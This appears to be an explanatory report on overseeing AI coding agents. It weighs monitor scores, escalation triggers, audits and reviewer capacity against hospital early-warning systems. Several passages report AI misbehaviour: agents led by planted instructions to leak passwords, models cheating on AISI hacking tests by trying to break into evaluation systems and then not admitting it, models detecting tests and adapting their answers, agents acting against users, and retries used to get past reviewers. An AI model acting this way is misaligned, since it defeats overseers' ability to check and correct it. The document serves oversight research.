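*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, the installable tools that let an agent browse the web, run code or send messages. An overseer can check in advance what a skill can do, but not whether a particular use of it will be safe. For example, a skill that runs commands is harmless when it lists the user's files, but dangerous if the agent has just read instructions on a web page to find passwords and send them elsewhere.

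STARS gives each proposed use of a skill two ratings and takes their weighted average. One depends only on the skill's permissions, description and source. The other is based on the user's request and runtime context, such as whether earlier tool results came from a trustworthy source and whether untrusted material is about to flow into a risky action.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of 450 examples. One set contained familiar kinds of attack and harmless requests. The other contained only cases built around a kind of attack missing from the training data, in which instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. The measure in the table is roughly the average positive predictive value as a reviewer works down the ranking, so a random order scores the same as the base rate.

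| Ranking based on | Familiar cases | New kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.169 | 0.364 |
| Skill alone | 0.188 | 0.339 |
| Request alone | 0.189 | 0.399 |
| Request and runtime context | 0.195 | 0.405 |
| Weighted average of both ratings | 0.204 | 0.439 |

Runtime context improved the ranking only slightly, but it made more difference at the top, where reviewers would start. Among the 45 highest-ranked cases in the new-attack set, 24 were high-risk when the rating included runtime context, compared with 18 when it used the request alone.

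The weighted average gave the best ranking, but on familiar cases its scores were further from the true risk levels, with an average gap of 0.28 compared with 0.22 for the contextual rating. The larger gap matters little if an overseer only needs an order in which to review cases, but escalating when the probability of harm exceeds *c* / *L* requires an accurate probability.

The results may not carry over to real agents. Zhang and colleagues produced many of the examples by rewriting others with templates and a language model. The formula that set the exact risk levels also used some of the same contextual evidence as the rating, though the methods still ranked in the same order when the researchers left that part out.

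One version of STARS also shows how averaging can mask a strong signal. It weights the skill rating at 0.55 and the contextual rating at 0.45, and escalates when the weighted average reaches 0.60. A contextual rating of 1, the maximum, with a skill rating of 0 gives an average of 0.45, and the reverse gives 0.55, so the agent goes ahead in both cases. Neither rating can cause an escalation without some support from the other, much as under a both-positive rule.

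In the new-attack set, this version caught 34 of the 216 uses that called for escalation or blocking and allowed 208 of the 234 harmless ones. A version with lower thresholds and more weight on context caught 112 but allowed only 120 of the harmless ones.

More context also helped the monitor in Claude Code. The outside testers mentioned earlier, from the British AI safety start-up Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the monitor mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

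In the set that Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught half of the attacks it had previously missed but newly missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Since it had initially missed 12% of attacks, it caught about six more and newly missed about two in every 100. Anthropic did not publish false-positive rates for this test, so part of the improvement may come from the monitor being stricter rather than better informed. The attacks were also more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% does not apply to ordinary use.

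Some of this information would make a poor trigger by itself. Sending code to a server is routine, and so is working with a public repository, but sending private code to a public repository is a leak. A monitor can detect this combination if its input shows that the code is private and the repository is public. An overseer could instead write a trigger for each such combination, but would have to think of them all in advance.

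### When to keep a separate trigger

An overseer can use the same fact as an input to the score and as an escalation trigger. NEWS2 treats new confusion as both. Anthropic gave its monitor more context but kept its hard denies and still returns control to the user after repeated blocks.

A separate trigger is most clearly justified when it concerns the stakes. A suspicion score estimates how likely harm is, and adding points because a database is valuable would make it no longer a probability. Reassuring facts about the command could also bring the total back below the threshold, even though the loss would be just as large if harm occurred.

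Rare facts are another reason to use rules. If a fact appeared in only two of 100,000 past cases, nobody can estimate its weight reliably, and a regression may leave it out. When someone who understands the situation can see that the fact is decisive, as with the professor's broken leg, a rule is better than a guessed weight.

A trigger that would still work if the score failed is also worth keeping. A nurse on an understaffed ward may be very worried about a patient but have no time for extra checks or notes. Without those records, the CONCERN model could underestimate the nurse's concern, but the nurse can still phone for help.

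When a trigger would mostly repeat what the score already measures, as in Portsmouth, one compromise is to count the contextual factor in the score at ordinary levels and let it trigger escalation only when it is extreme. A nurse's mild worry could add a point or two to a patient's total, while a nurse who wanted a doctor immediately would get one regardless of the total.

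## Measuring how well rare dangerous cases are caught

To choose among these designs, an overseer needs to know how many dangerous cases each one misses, but common measures of performance don't show this when such cases are rare. In Birmingham, a rule that never alerted would have been correct for 99.8% of the daily NEWS2 totals, because only 580 of the 258,678 preceded serious harm within a day. Alerting at a total of 5 or more was correct for 94.7%. The useless rule scores higher because it raises no false alarms and its 580 misses barely change the percentage.

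For the same reason, staff learn little from a low score. At every threshold from 1 to 10, at least 99.8% of the scores below it were not followed by a serious event, but the same was true of patients in general.

### How few alerts precede a serious event

Pankhurst and colleagues could count misses because the hospital records deaths and intensive care admissions whatever the patient's score. Staff were also still responding to alerts from an older score, so the NEWS2 totals had relatively little influence on who got help. The table uses the first total of each day to show what would have happened at several thresholds.

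| Threshold | Alerts | Events caught (of 580) | Sensitivity | Reviews per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 184,867 | 534 | 92% | 347 |
| 3 or more | 53,713 | 383 | 66% | 141 |
| 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | 46% | 52 |
| 7 or more | 3,824 | 153 | 26% | 25 |
| 10 or more | 613 | 51 | 9% | 12 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 catches 115 more events and requires about 87 extra reviews for each additional event caught. Lowering it further to 3 catches another 115, but requires about 347 extra reviews per event.

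These figures allow for only one score per patient per day, but nurses took four to five. If a review takes an hour, as Pankhurst and colleagues assumed, responding to every total of 5 or more would occupy 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 inpatients. Responding at most once a day to each patient would occupy 2.6. The researchers warn that this work could compete with ward rounds and with visits to patients who report symptoms. Those visits matter because more than half of the events followed a total below 5.

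### Why the area under the curve misleads

Researchers often compare early warning scores by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score ranks patients. This measure doesn't account for the base rate, and it includes thresholds so low that no hospital could respond to all the alerts.

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) compares two invented scores on wards where 2% of patients deteriorate each day. One has an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 and the other 0.88. At its best usable threshold, the first catches 85% of deteriorating patients with 16 calls a day per 100 patients. The second catches 70% with six calls. The first score needs ten more calls a day to catch 0.3 more patients, or about 33 extra calls for each additional patient caught. A hospital short of doctors could reasonably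 prefer the score with the smaller area.

A monitor can have a nearly perfect area under the curve and still catch nothing when reviewers see only a tiny share of the traffic. Suppose it ranks every dangerous action above 99% of the harmless ones but below the other 1%. Its area under the curve is 0.99. A company with a million actions a month that can review only the 5,000 highest-ranked would catch no dangerous actions, because about 10,000 harmless ones rank above all of them.

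The area also depends on which scores the researchers count. In Birmingham, for the same patients and scoring system, it was 0.78 using the first score of each day and 0.85 using all scores. Staff measure patients more often once the patients look ill, and recorded an average of nine scores in the day before a serious event. Counting every score therefore gives extra weight to patients whom staff already knew to be at risk. A company could make the same mistake by counting 30 flagged actions from one runaway session as 30 successes.

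Sensitivity at a fixed number of reviews is a better measure. The overseer decides how many reviews there is time for, sets the threshold that produces that number, and reports the share of dangerous cases caught. In Birmingham, NEWS2 catches 46% of the events at about five reviews a day per 100 patients, and 26% at 1.5. An overseer can compare any other rule with NEWS2 at the same workload.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a similar measure, sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate. The two measures are nearly equivalent while traffic is constant, but a fixed rate doesn't limit the workload. At a 1% false-positive rate, 10,000 harmless actions produce 100 false alarms and a million produce 10,000, so a growing company has to recalculate the rate.

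### How many dangerous cases a test needs

A measured sensitivity may still be far from the true one. The likely size of the error depends on the number of dangerous cases in the test, so adding harmless cases does not reduce it. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for three of the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode's two-pass check.

| Measure | Cases tested | Result | 95% interval |
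|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, real oversteps | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Miss rate, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| False-positive rate, ordinary actions | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The company knows quite precisely how often its monitor interrupts ordinary work, but the true miss rate on oversteps like those 52 could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which is half to nearly double the published figure. Even a 30% miss rate would be a great improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. A team that carefully reviews every command might switch to the monitor if the rate were 9% but not if it were 30%.

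The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the first pass and compare versions of the monitor. Jarmak warns that choosing a threshold and reporting its performance on the same small set makes the results look too good, so the true miss rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

A perfect result on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* dangerous cases is

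(1 − *m*)ⁿ

A monitor with a miss rate of about 3 / *n* has a 5% chance of catching all *n* dangerous cases in a test. If auto mode's monitor had caught all 52 oversteps, its true miss rate could therefore still have been almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 dangerous cases with no misses, or about 475 with one. A company with 20 dangerous actions a month would need 15 months to collect 300, even if it found every one, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent or the monitor.

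Tests of agents have the same problem. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent repeated business tasks. On one task involving a change request, it did damage in 4 of 32 runs, so a single run would have looked safe seven times out of eight. On many other tasks, it did no damage in eight runs, but the 95% intervals for its damage rate on those tasks extend to 37%.

### When nobody looks at the misses

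Verification bias arises when investigators establish the truth mainly for the cases a test flagged. A hospital eventually learns when a patient with a low score dies. But if an agent copies a password to an outside server and the monitor allows it, nothing may prompt anyone to look.

In the earlier example of a million actions, the score flagged 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. A company that reviews only flagged actions would find those 16 and have no record of the other four. Its records would look the same if the score had missed 400. If a customer's complaint revealed one of the four misses, the company might calculate a sensitivity of 16 out of 17, or 94%, when the true figure is 80%. The Martha's Rule data had the opposite distortion, because people mostly phoned about patients the score had not flagged.

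OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents illustrate how hard it is to measure whether a monitor catches rare dangerous cases. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the most severe alert. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

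The match with employees' reports is useful evidence because it tests the monitor on cases that people found by other means. Its strength depends on the number of reports. With ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, and with 300 the limit would be 1%. Employees also report only what they notice, and a monitor is likely to catch conspicuous misbehaviour more often than subtle misbehaviour. The lack of severe alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised a severe case.

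More analysis of the same records cannot fill this gap. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) gives a formal argument that an audit cannot recover facts about deployment that nobody recorded. If two different histories would leave identical records, no calculation on those records can show which one happened, so the overseer needs new evidence.

### Random audits of unflagged cases

The most direct remedy is to have someone examine a random sample of unflagged cases. A random audit can find kinds of danger that nobody had thought of, and it needs no assumptions about where the monitor fails.

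Random sampling works well when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether research staff understand work that AI has produced for them. If a quarter of the possible checks would fail, 17 chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

Random audits of unflagged actions are prohibitively expensive when dangerous actions are rare. In the million-action example, the score leaves 994,984 actions unflagged, and four of them are dangerous. A random audit of 1,000 has a 0.4% chance of finding any of the four. If it finds none, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3,000 unflagged actions are dangerous. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one, the company would have to review about 680,000 actions, which would cost almost 14 million dollars at 20 dollars each.

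Overseers are more likely to find missed actions if they sample more heavily where they expect them. Two of the four missed actions are among the 9,952 that set off the trigger but had a low score, so reviewing all of those would find half the misses for about 1% of the work. But the company doesn't know this in advance, and it still has to sample from the remaining 985,032 actions to learn anything about them.

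Jarmak points out that results from such a sample must be reweighted to represent normal traffic. If auditors examine 1,000 actions from each group, each dangerous action they find in the smaller group represents about ten in normal traffic, while each one they find in the larger group represents 985. The estimate is therefore very unstable, because finding a single dangerous action in the larger group would change it greatly.

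Auditors can also miss dangerous actions. If they recognise only half of those in a sample, their estimate of how many the oversight system missed will be half the true number. An auditor with the full log and plenty of time should do better than the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous prompts, but may still miss some.

Security alerts, customer complaints and restored backups are easier to collect as evidence, and are the closest equivalent to a hospital's record of deaths. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes one example in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Staff had misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The alert did not depend on a language model's assessment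 of the session. Such records leave out any harm that nobody has noticed yet.

### Planted test cases

An overseer can also solve the shortage of examples by planting dangerous cases and counting how many the monitor flags. Reviewing 300 planted cases at $20 each would cost at most $6,000, plus the work of writing them and making sure they can do no harm. If the monitor caught them all, its miss rate on cases of that kind would probably be below 1%.

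Planted cases can also test people, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did, and show whether someone who receives an alert acts on it.

Planted cases can't be used to estimate the base rate of dangerous actions, because the overseer decides how many to plant. Without the base rate, nobody can calculate the positive predictive value in real use or the number of dangerous actions getting through. Planted cases also cover only the dangers their writers thought of.

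The main problem with artificial cases is that they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Auto mode's monitor missed a much smaller share of the artificial data leaks than of the real oversteps, even though many of the leaks were disguised. Sending a secret to an unknown server is wrong whatever the user asked for, but in most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had to judge whether the user had consented. A test writer who starts from an obviously bad action tends to leave out that ambiguity. The two sets also contain different kinds of danger, so the difference in miss rates can't be attributed to artificiality alone.

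Test cases can also be too hard. Testers who search for a monitor's weaknesses will collect cases that rarely arise in ordinary work, as the researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich may have done in their stress test of auto mode. Such a result identifies weaknesses to fix but can't predict the miss rate in ordinary use. AISI reports in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that one monitor's miss rate depended heavily on how testers generated the cases, and that how to show such cases are representative is still an unsolved problem.

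Overseers should therefore report real and artificial cases separately. Combining Anthropic's two sets would give a miss rate of about 6% on 1,052 cases, with a narrow interval. But 95% of those cases are artificial, so the combined rate would be very weak evidence of how often real oversteps are missed.

### Patients do not try to look well

A more basic limit of the medical comparison is that a capable AI model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching or testing it. A patient may play down pain in order to go home, but their oxygen saturation doesn't change because a hospital is evaluating NEWS2.

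OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use. Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal the test, so convincing tests take more work to build.

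This affects some measurements more than others. If testers insert a dangerous command into the record that a monitor reads, the agent's behaviour doesn't affect the result, because the agent didn't choose the command. If they measure how often an agent oversteps, or how well a monitor catches the actions the agent chooses, a change in the agent's behaviour during tests can bias the result. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

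Jarmak's tests leave out words that suggest an evaluation, but this does not prove that the agent would act the same way unobserved. Random audits of ordinary work are less exposed to this problem because they add nothing to the task for the agent to notice, although an agent could still change its behavior because it knows its developer keeps logs.

Asking models is also less reliable than asking patients. The daily question in English hospitals works because most patients want staff to know if they feel worse. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during its hacking tests, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, since some may have misunderstood the rules, but an overseer who relied on their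 answers would still have missed some of the cheating.

The comparison with patients works best for honest mistakes. An agent that deletes a shared branch because it mistook the branch for its own has no reason to hide the deletion. Anthropic tuned its monitor mainly to catch such mistakes and agents that do more than the user asked. When it introduced auto mode, the company said it was not currently seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice. But in METR's 44 incidents, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so overseers cannot assume that every failure is an honest mistake.

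AI models also change much faster than human bodies. Figures for NEWS2 from 2019 are still informative because patients deteriorate much as they did then. A monitor's miss rate applies to a particular agent and monitor version, and Reid and colleagues note that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies therefore need to repeat these measurements whenever they change the agent or the monitor, using test cases that neither the developers nor the models have seen.

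## What happens after an escalation

Under the measures in the previous section, a dangerous case counts as caught once a rule flags it, but a flag prevents harm only if someone able to act responds in time. The best evidence comes from hospital studies that tested whole systems, from the first reading to the treatment, and measured patient outcomes.

### Emergency teams in 23 hospitals

The MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005), tested teams that come to any ward patient who meets their calling criteria. Each team had at least one doctor and a nurse from the emergency department or intensive care. Staff could call the team because of a single extreme sign, such as a pulse below 40 or above 140, or because they were seriously worried. The criteria did not include an aggregate score.

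The researchers randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team, while the other 11 kept their existing cardiac arrest teams. Staff at the 12 hospitals spent four months learning when to call the team, and the study then ran for six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | With the new team | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
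| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.19 | 4.68 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Any of these three outcomes | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. If the difference in the last row was real, about ten extra calls prevented one event, which would be a good use of the team's time. The trial was too small to distinguish that from no effect.

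Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, explain how this happened. The researchers had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. But events were rarer and hospitals more varied than expected, and they later estimated that they would have needed more than 100.

Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell during the study in the two groups combined. A hospital that compared only its own results before and after introducing a team could have credited the team with an improvement that was happening anyway.

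### A warning system for children

EPOCH tested the Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System in 21 hospitals in seven countries. Ten hospitals, assigned at random, introduced the system, and 11 continued without a severity score. The system combines a score with standard record-keeping and rules for monitoring, according to AHRQ PSNet (2018), a US patient safety website.

*Effect of a pediatric early warning system on all-cause mortality* (Parshuram, Dryden-Palmer and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 144,539 hospital stays. Deaths per 1,000 stays were 1.93 with the system and 1.56 without it. After adjustment for the hospitals' earlier rates, the odds of death were almost identical (odds ratio 1.01), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.69, so the results are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

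Deaths were rarer than expected in both groups. In MD Magazine's *Bedside pediatric early warning system does not reduce all-cause mortality*, Parshuram questions whether hospitals should aim for lower mortality when it is already close to zero and some patients cannot be cured.

The system seemed to reduce late admissions to intensive care, from 0.84 to 0.50 per 1,000 patient-days (a 23% reduction after adjustment). But Patient Safety Solutions' *Pediatric Early Warning System Fails* (2018) points out that related outcomes did not improve. Urgent calls to doctors, resuscitation teams or intensive care did not differ significantly either. Staff may have called earlier rather than more often, but if the system did not change when help came, it is unlikely to have changed much else.

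The BedsidePEWS score ranks patients well. *Adherence to the bedside paediatric early warning system (BedsidePEWS)* cites a comparison of 18 paediatric systems in which the score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88.

### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

The most favourable of the three results comes from Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that uses vital signs, laboratory tests and medical history to rate each ward patient's risk every hour. The model raises an alert when it estimates at least an 8% chance that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.

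Ward staff do not see the score. The alert goes to a specially trained nurse at another site, who reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse has no patients of their own, so they can go to the bedside, assess the patient and call the doctor. The doctor may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or request an urgent palliative care consultation. Meanwhile the remote nurse checks that staff are following the procedure.

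Nineteen hospitals adopted the system one after another between 2016 and 2019. The study compared 15,487 stays in which an alert led to this response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the hospital did not yet have the system. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Admissions to intensive care also fell, whereas they rose in the CONCERN trial. Patients who triggered no alert did not die more often, so there was no sign that the extra attention to other patients harmed them.

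The study was not randomised, and the comparison group included patients from the year before the first hospital started. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for trends over time, but they found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring that would explain the lower mortality. They accept that a broader change in hospital culture might be responsible, and the general improvement during MERIT is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

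### Why the results differ

One weakness of MERIT was that staff often didn't call the team. Of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, the team had seen only 30%. The trial was designed to detect a 30% reduction in events. If the team saw only about 30% of the patients who would otherwise have had an event, it would have had to prevent almost all of those patients' events to achieve that reduction. The true share may have been somewhat higher, because this count leaves out patients whom the team kept out of intensive care.

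More preparation might have helped. Another hospital spent 12 months preparing staff and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients having major surgery, 5.6 times the MERIT rate. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports that fewer of these patients died in the long term. But this was a single hospital, and surgical patients may need more calls than the general mix of patients in MERIT.

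Staff also cannot call about a deterioration that nobody has measured. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary on MERIT, suggests that more frequent assessments or more advanced monitoring might have found more patients who could benefit. Kaiser's hourly score solves only part of this problem, since it depends on what staff have entered in the record. A study in Ottawa is testing whether continuous monitoring is practical, though not whether it saves lives. In *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration*, Tran, Ramchandani and colleagues (2025) describe the study's sensors, which update a score every minute and alert the rapid response team directly.

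Who receives the alert may also matter. Escobar and colleagues contrast their system with an automated version of NEWS at another institution, where frontline nurses largely ignored the score and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. Kaiser instead sent the alerts to people whose job was to deal with them.

However, one randomised trial that also sent alerts straight to a response team had disappointing results. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) covered 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. With the alerts, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% when the researchers hid them. Stays were shorter with the alerts, but mortality did not change. A trial of that size could easily miss a 16% reduction in deaths, so Kaiser's choice of recipient remains a plausible explanation,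 though nobody has properly tested it.

Many of the hospitals in MERIT kept or added medical emergency teams without waiting for better evidence. All 12 that introduced a team still had one in 2007, and five of the 11 comparison hospitals had added one by 2005, according to *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand*.

### Why staff do not call

Ede and colleagues observed hospital wards and saw staff shortages, poor handovers and tension within teams interfere with escalation. Staff found it especially hard to get help for patients on a ward that did not belong to the patients' own medical team. One coordinator had to phone three teams to arrange a review of such a patient, and said that nobody wanted to take responsibility for them.

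Another patient's oxygen level fell at 11 p.m., according to their notes. The nurse called a junior doctor, who said to call intensive care. Intensive care said to call the ear, nose and throat team, which did not answer. Intensive care eventually came at the junior doctor's request, and the two specialist teams then disagreed about whether the patient needed a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck to help with breathing. The nurse had recognised the problem and followed the instructions, but it was unclear who was responsible for the response.

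Fear and hierarchy make it harder for staff to call for help. Ede and colleagues review earlier research in which some staff were anxious about escalating or feared that others would think they were not coping. Senior staff were more likely to get help, partly because they expressed their concerns more effectively. A junior nurse may therefore need stronger evidence than a senior one to get the same response.

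False alarms also lead staff to believe that they can safely ignore alerts. If each alert independently carried the 1.9% risk found in Birmingham, a nurse who ignored 30 of them would have a 56% chance of seeing no harm follow.

### Graded responses for AI agents

Software can remove some of these obstacles. A monitor can block a command without anyone having to persuade a senior colleague first, and its response can vary with how serious the problem seems. Claude Code's auto mode has four levels of response.

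| Response | When auto mode uses it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Material the agent has read seems to contain planted instructions, or a helper agent's completed work looks suspicious | Very little |
| Deny and continue | The monitor judges an action to be dangerous | Usually one retry |
| Ask a person | The monitor has denied three actions in a row, or 20 in the session | An interruption, and a delay until someone answers |
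| Stop | The session reaches the same limit with no user available | An unfinished task |

A warning tells the agent to be suspicious of what it has just read and return to the user's request. A denial blocks the action, gives the agent the reason, and tells it to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. For example, an agent that is not allowed to delete a shared branch could leave it in place and finish the rest of the task.

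A company can afford false alarms if responding to each one is cheap. Suppose its agents take a million checked actions a month, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. Having a person review all 4,000 blocked actions at $20 each would cost $80,000. If each block instead led to a retry that used 10 cents of computing time, the total would be $400. Anthropic says that retrying makes false positives "survivable", since ending the session each time would ruin long tasks. The remote nurses at Kaiser also make false alarms less disruptive, because they can check a record without interrupting anyone on the ward.

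The saving is smaller if the agent has no safe alternative, since a wrong denial then blocks the task itself.

### Repeated denials as a trigger

Three denials in a row are a contextual trigger, since they bring in a person whether or not the monitor would block the next action. They can also be much stronger evidence than a single denial.

Consider an agent that keeps trying to do something unauthorised. With the 17% miss rate in Anthropic's tests, the monitor would block three such attempts in a row 57% of the time (0.83³), if each attempt were independent. Now consider an agent doing harmless work. The monitor blocks its first action by mistake 0.4% of the time. The retry resembles the original, so assume that the monitor blocks each retry 30% of the time. The chance of three denials is then

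0.004 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800.

Three denials give a likelihood ratio of about 1,600, compared with about 200 for a single denial. The result depends on the assumed 30%. If the monitor always repeated its mistake on the retries, three denials would be no stronger evidence than one.

A limit on denials also stops an agent from succeeding by retrying. If attempts were independent and each had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a monitor that detects the danger once will probably detect it again, but allowing unlimited retries would still be unwise.

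Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar limit. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system interrupts the agent if, while working on one user message, it receives three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Anything other than a denial resets the first count, and the second catches denials that are spread out. OpenAI says it stops the agent partly to discourage attempts to game the reviewer. The user can then choose a denied action and approve it for one retry. The system does not treat a review that times out as evidence that the action is unsafe.

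The second count has an advantage over Anthropic's total of 20 per session, which false alarms alone will reach if a session is long enough. OpenAI says its reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, so 50 reviews would produce about half a denial on average. Ten denials in 50 reviews would be a clear sign of something unusual, however long the agent had been working.

When auto mode reaches its limit, it returns to manual approvals. The person approving knows what the task was for, but paid testers approved these prompts more and more readily as a session went on. A person is more likely to make a good decision if the request shows what the monitor blocked and why, not just the next command.

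### Setting thresholds by reviewer capacity

A company that sends alerts to people needs to set the alert threshold so that they can keep up. Suppose one reviewer can complete six reviews an hour, and the agents take 2,000 checked actions an hour. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor flags 83% of those, it will produce about 0.17 correct alerts an hour. The rest of the reviewer's capacity is available for false alarms.

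The reviewer cannot plan to be busy all the time, because alerts do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait, including the review itself:

average hours to a finished review = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − alerts per hour)

The highest false-positive rate then depends on how long an alert can wait.

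| Alerts per hour | Average time to a finished review | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 0.14% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 0.19% |
| 5 | 1 hour | 0.24% |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 0.27% |
| 6 or more | Grows without limit | Not sustainable |

If the company wants reviews finished within half an hour on average, it can accept four alerts an hour. About 3.83 of these can be false, which is 0.19% of 2,000. Accepting five would double the wait.

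At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, there would be eight false alarms an hour. The reviewer would fall behind by more than two alerts an hour and have about 17 waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift. A second reviewer would bring the average time down to about 19 minutes. The company could instead let agents retry after a denial and send a person only the sessions with three denials in a row. Under the assumptions in the previous example, harmless work would then produce about 0.7 escalations an hour, well within one reviewer's capacity.

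Raising the threshold would also reduce the queue, but the monitor would miss more of the dangerous actions. The company should compare the threshold at which its reviewers can keep up with the one that the expected losses justify. If many actions are worth reviewing but nobody has time to review them, the company needs more reviewers, a better monitor or fewer agents.

At Kaiser's threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches only 49% of deteriorations. The plan for the Ottawa study is to adjust the threshold as it runs, to limit false alerts while still detecting patients who are getting worse.

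### Proposals on capacity and ownership

Two works from 2026 propose ways for companies to organise these responses. Neither set of proposals has been through anything like the hospital trials.

Jarmak proposes sending each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can check it, which would leave people more time for cases that need them. Jarmak also recommends limiting how much new work a system accepts when a shared service is overloaded, and reserving some capacity for recovery, because unlimited retries add to the load just when capacity has fallen. That advice is about computing services, but retries can overload reviewers too. If a faulty update makes every agent retry a blocked action, the review queue could fill with copies of one false alarm and delay the review of a real emergency.

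Each escalation also needs a responsible person with the power to act on it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the action goes ahead even if the reviewer rejects it, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the action. A company can check which it has by rejecting a harmless test action and seeing whether it runs. Jarmak would assign responsibility only to people who have control, so a reviewer who cannot stop an agent should not be answerable for what it does.

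Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government, warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". They propose that organisations work out who can act on each risk, based on who governs the agents involved. A company that runs all the agents can stop any of them. If several companies share a platform, each can stop only its own agents and needs agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be nobody to contact. They suggest that policymakers use the framework to find risks that no existing organisation can handle.
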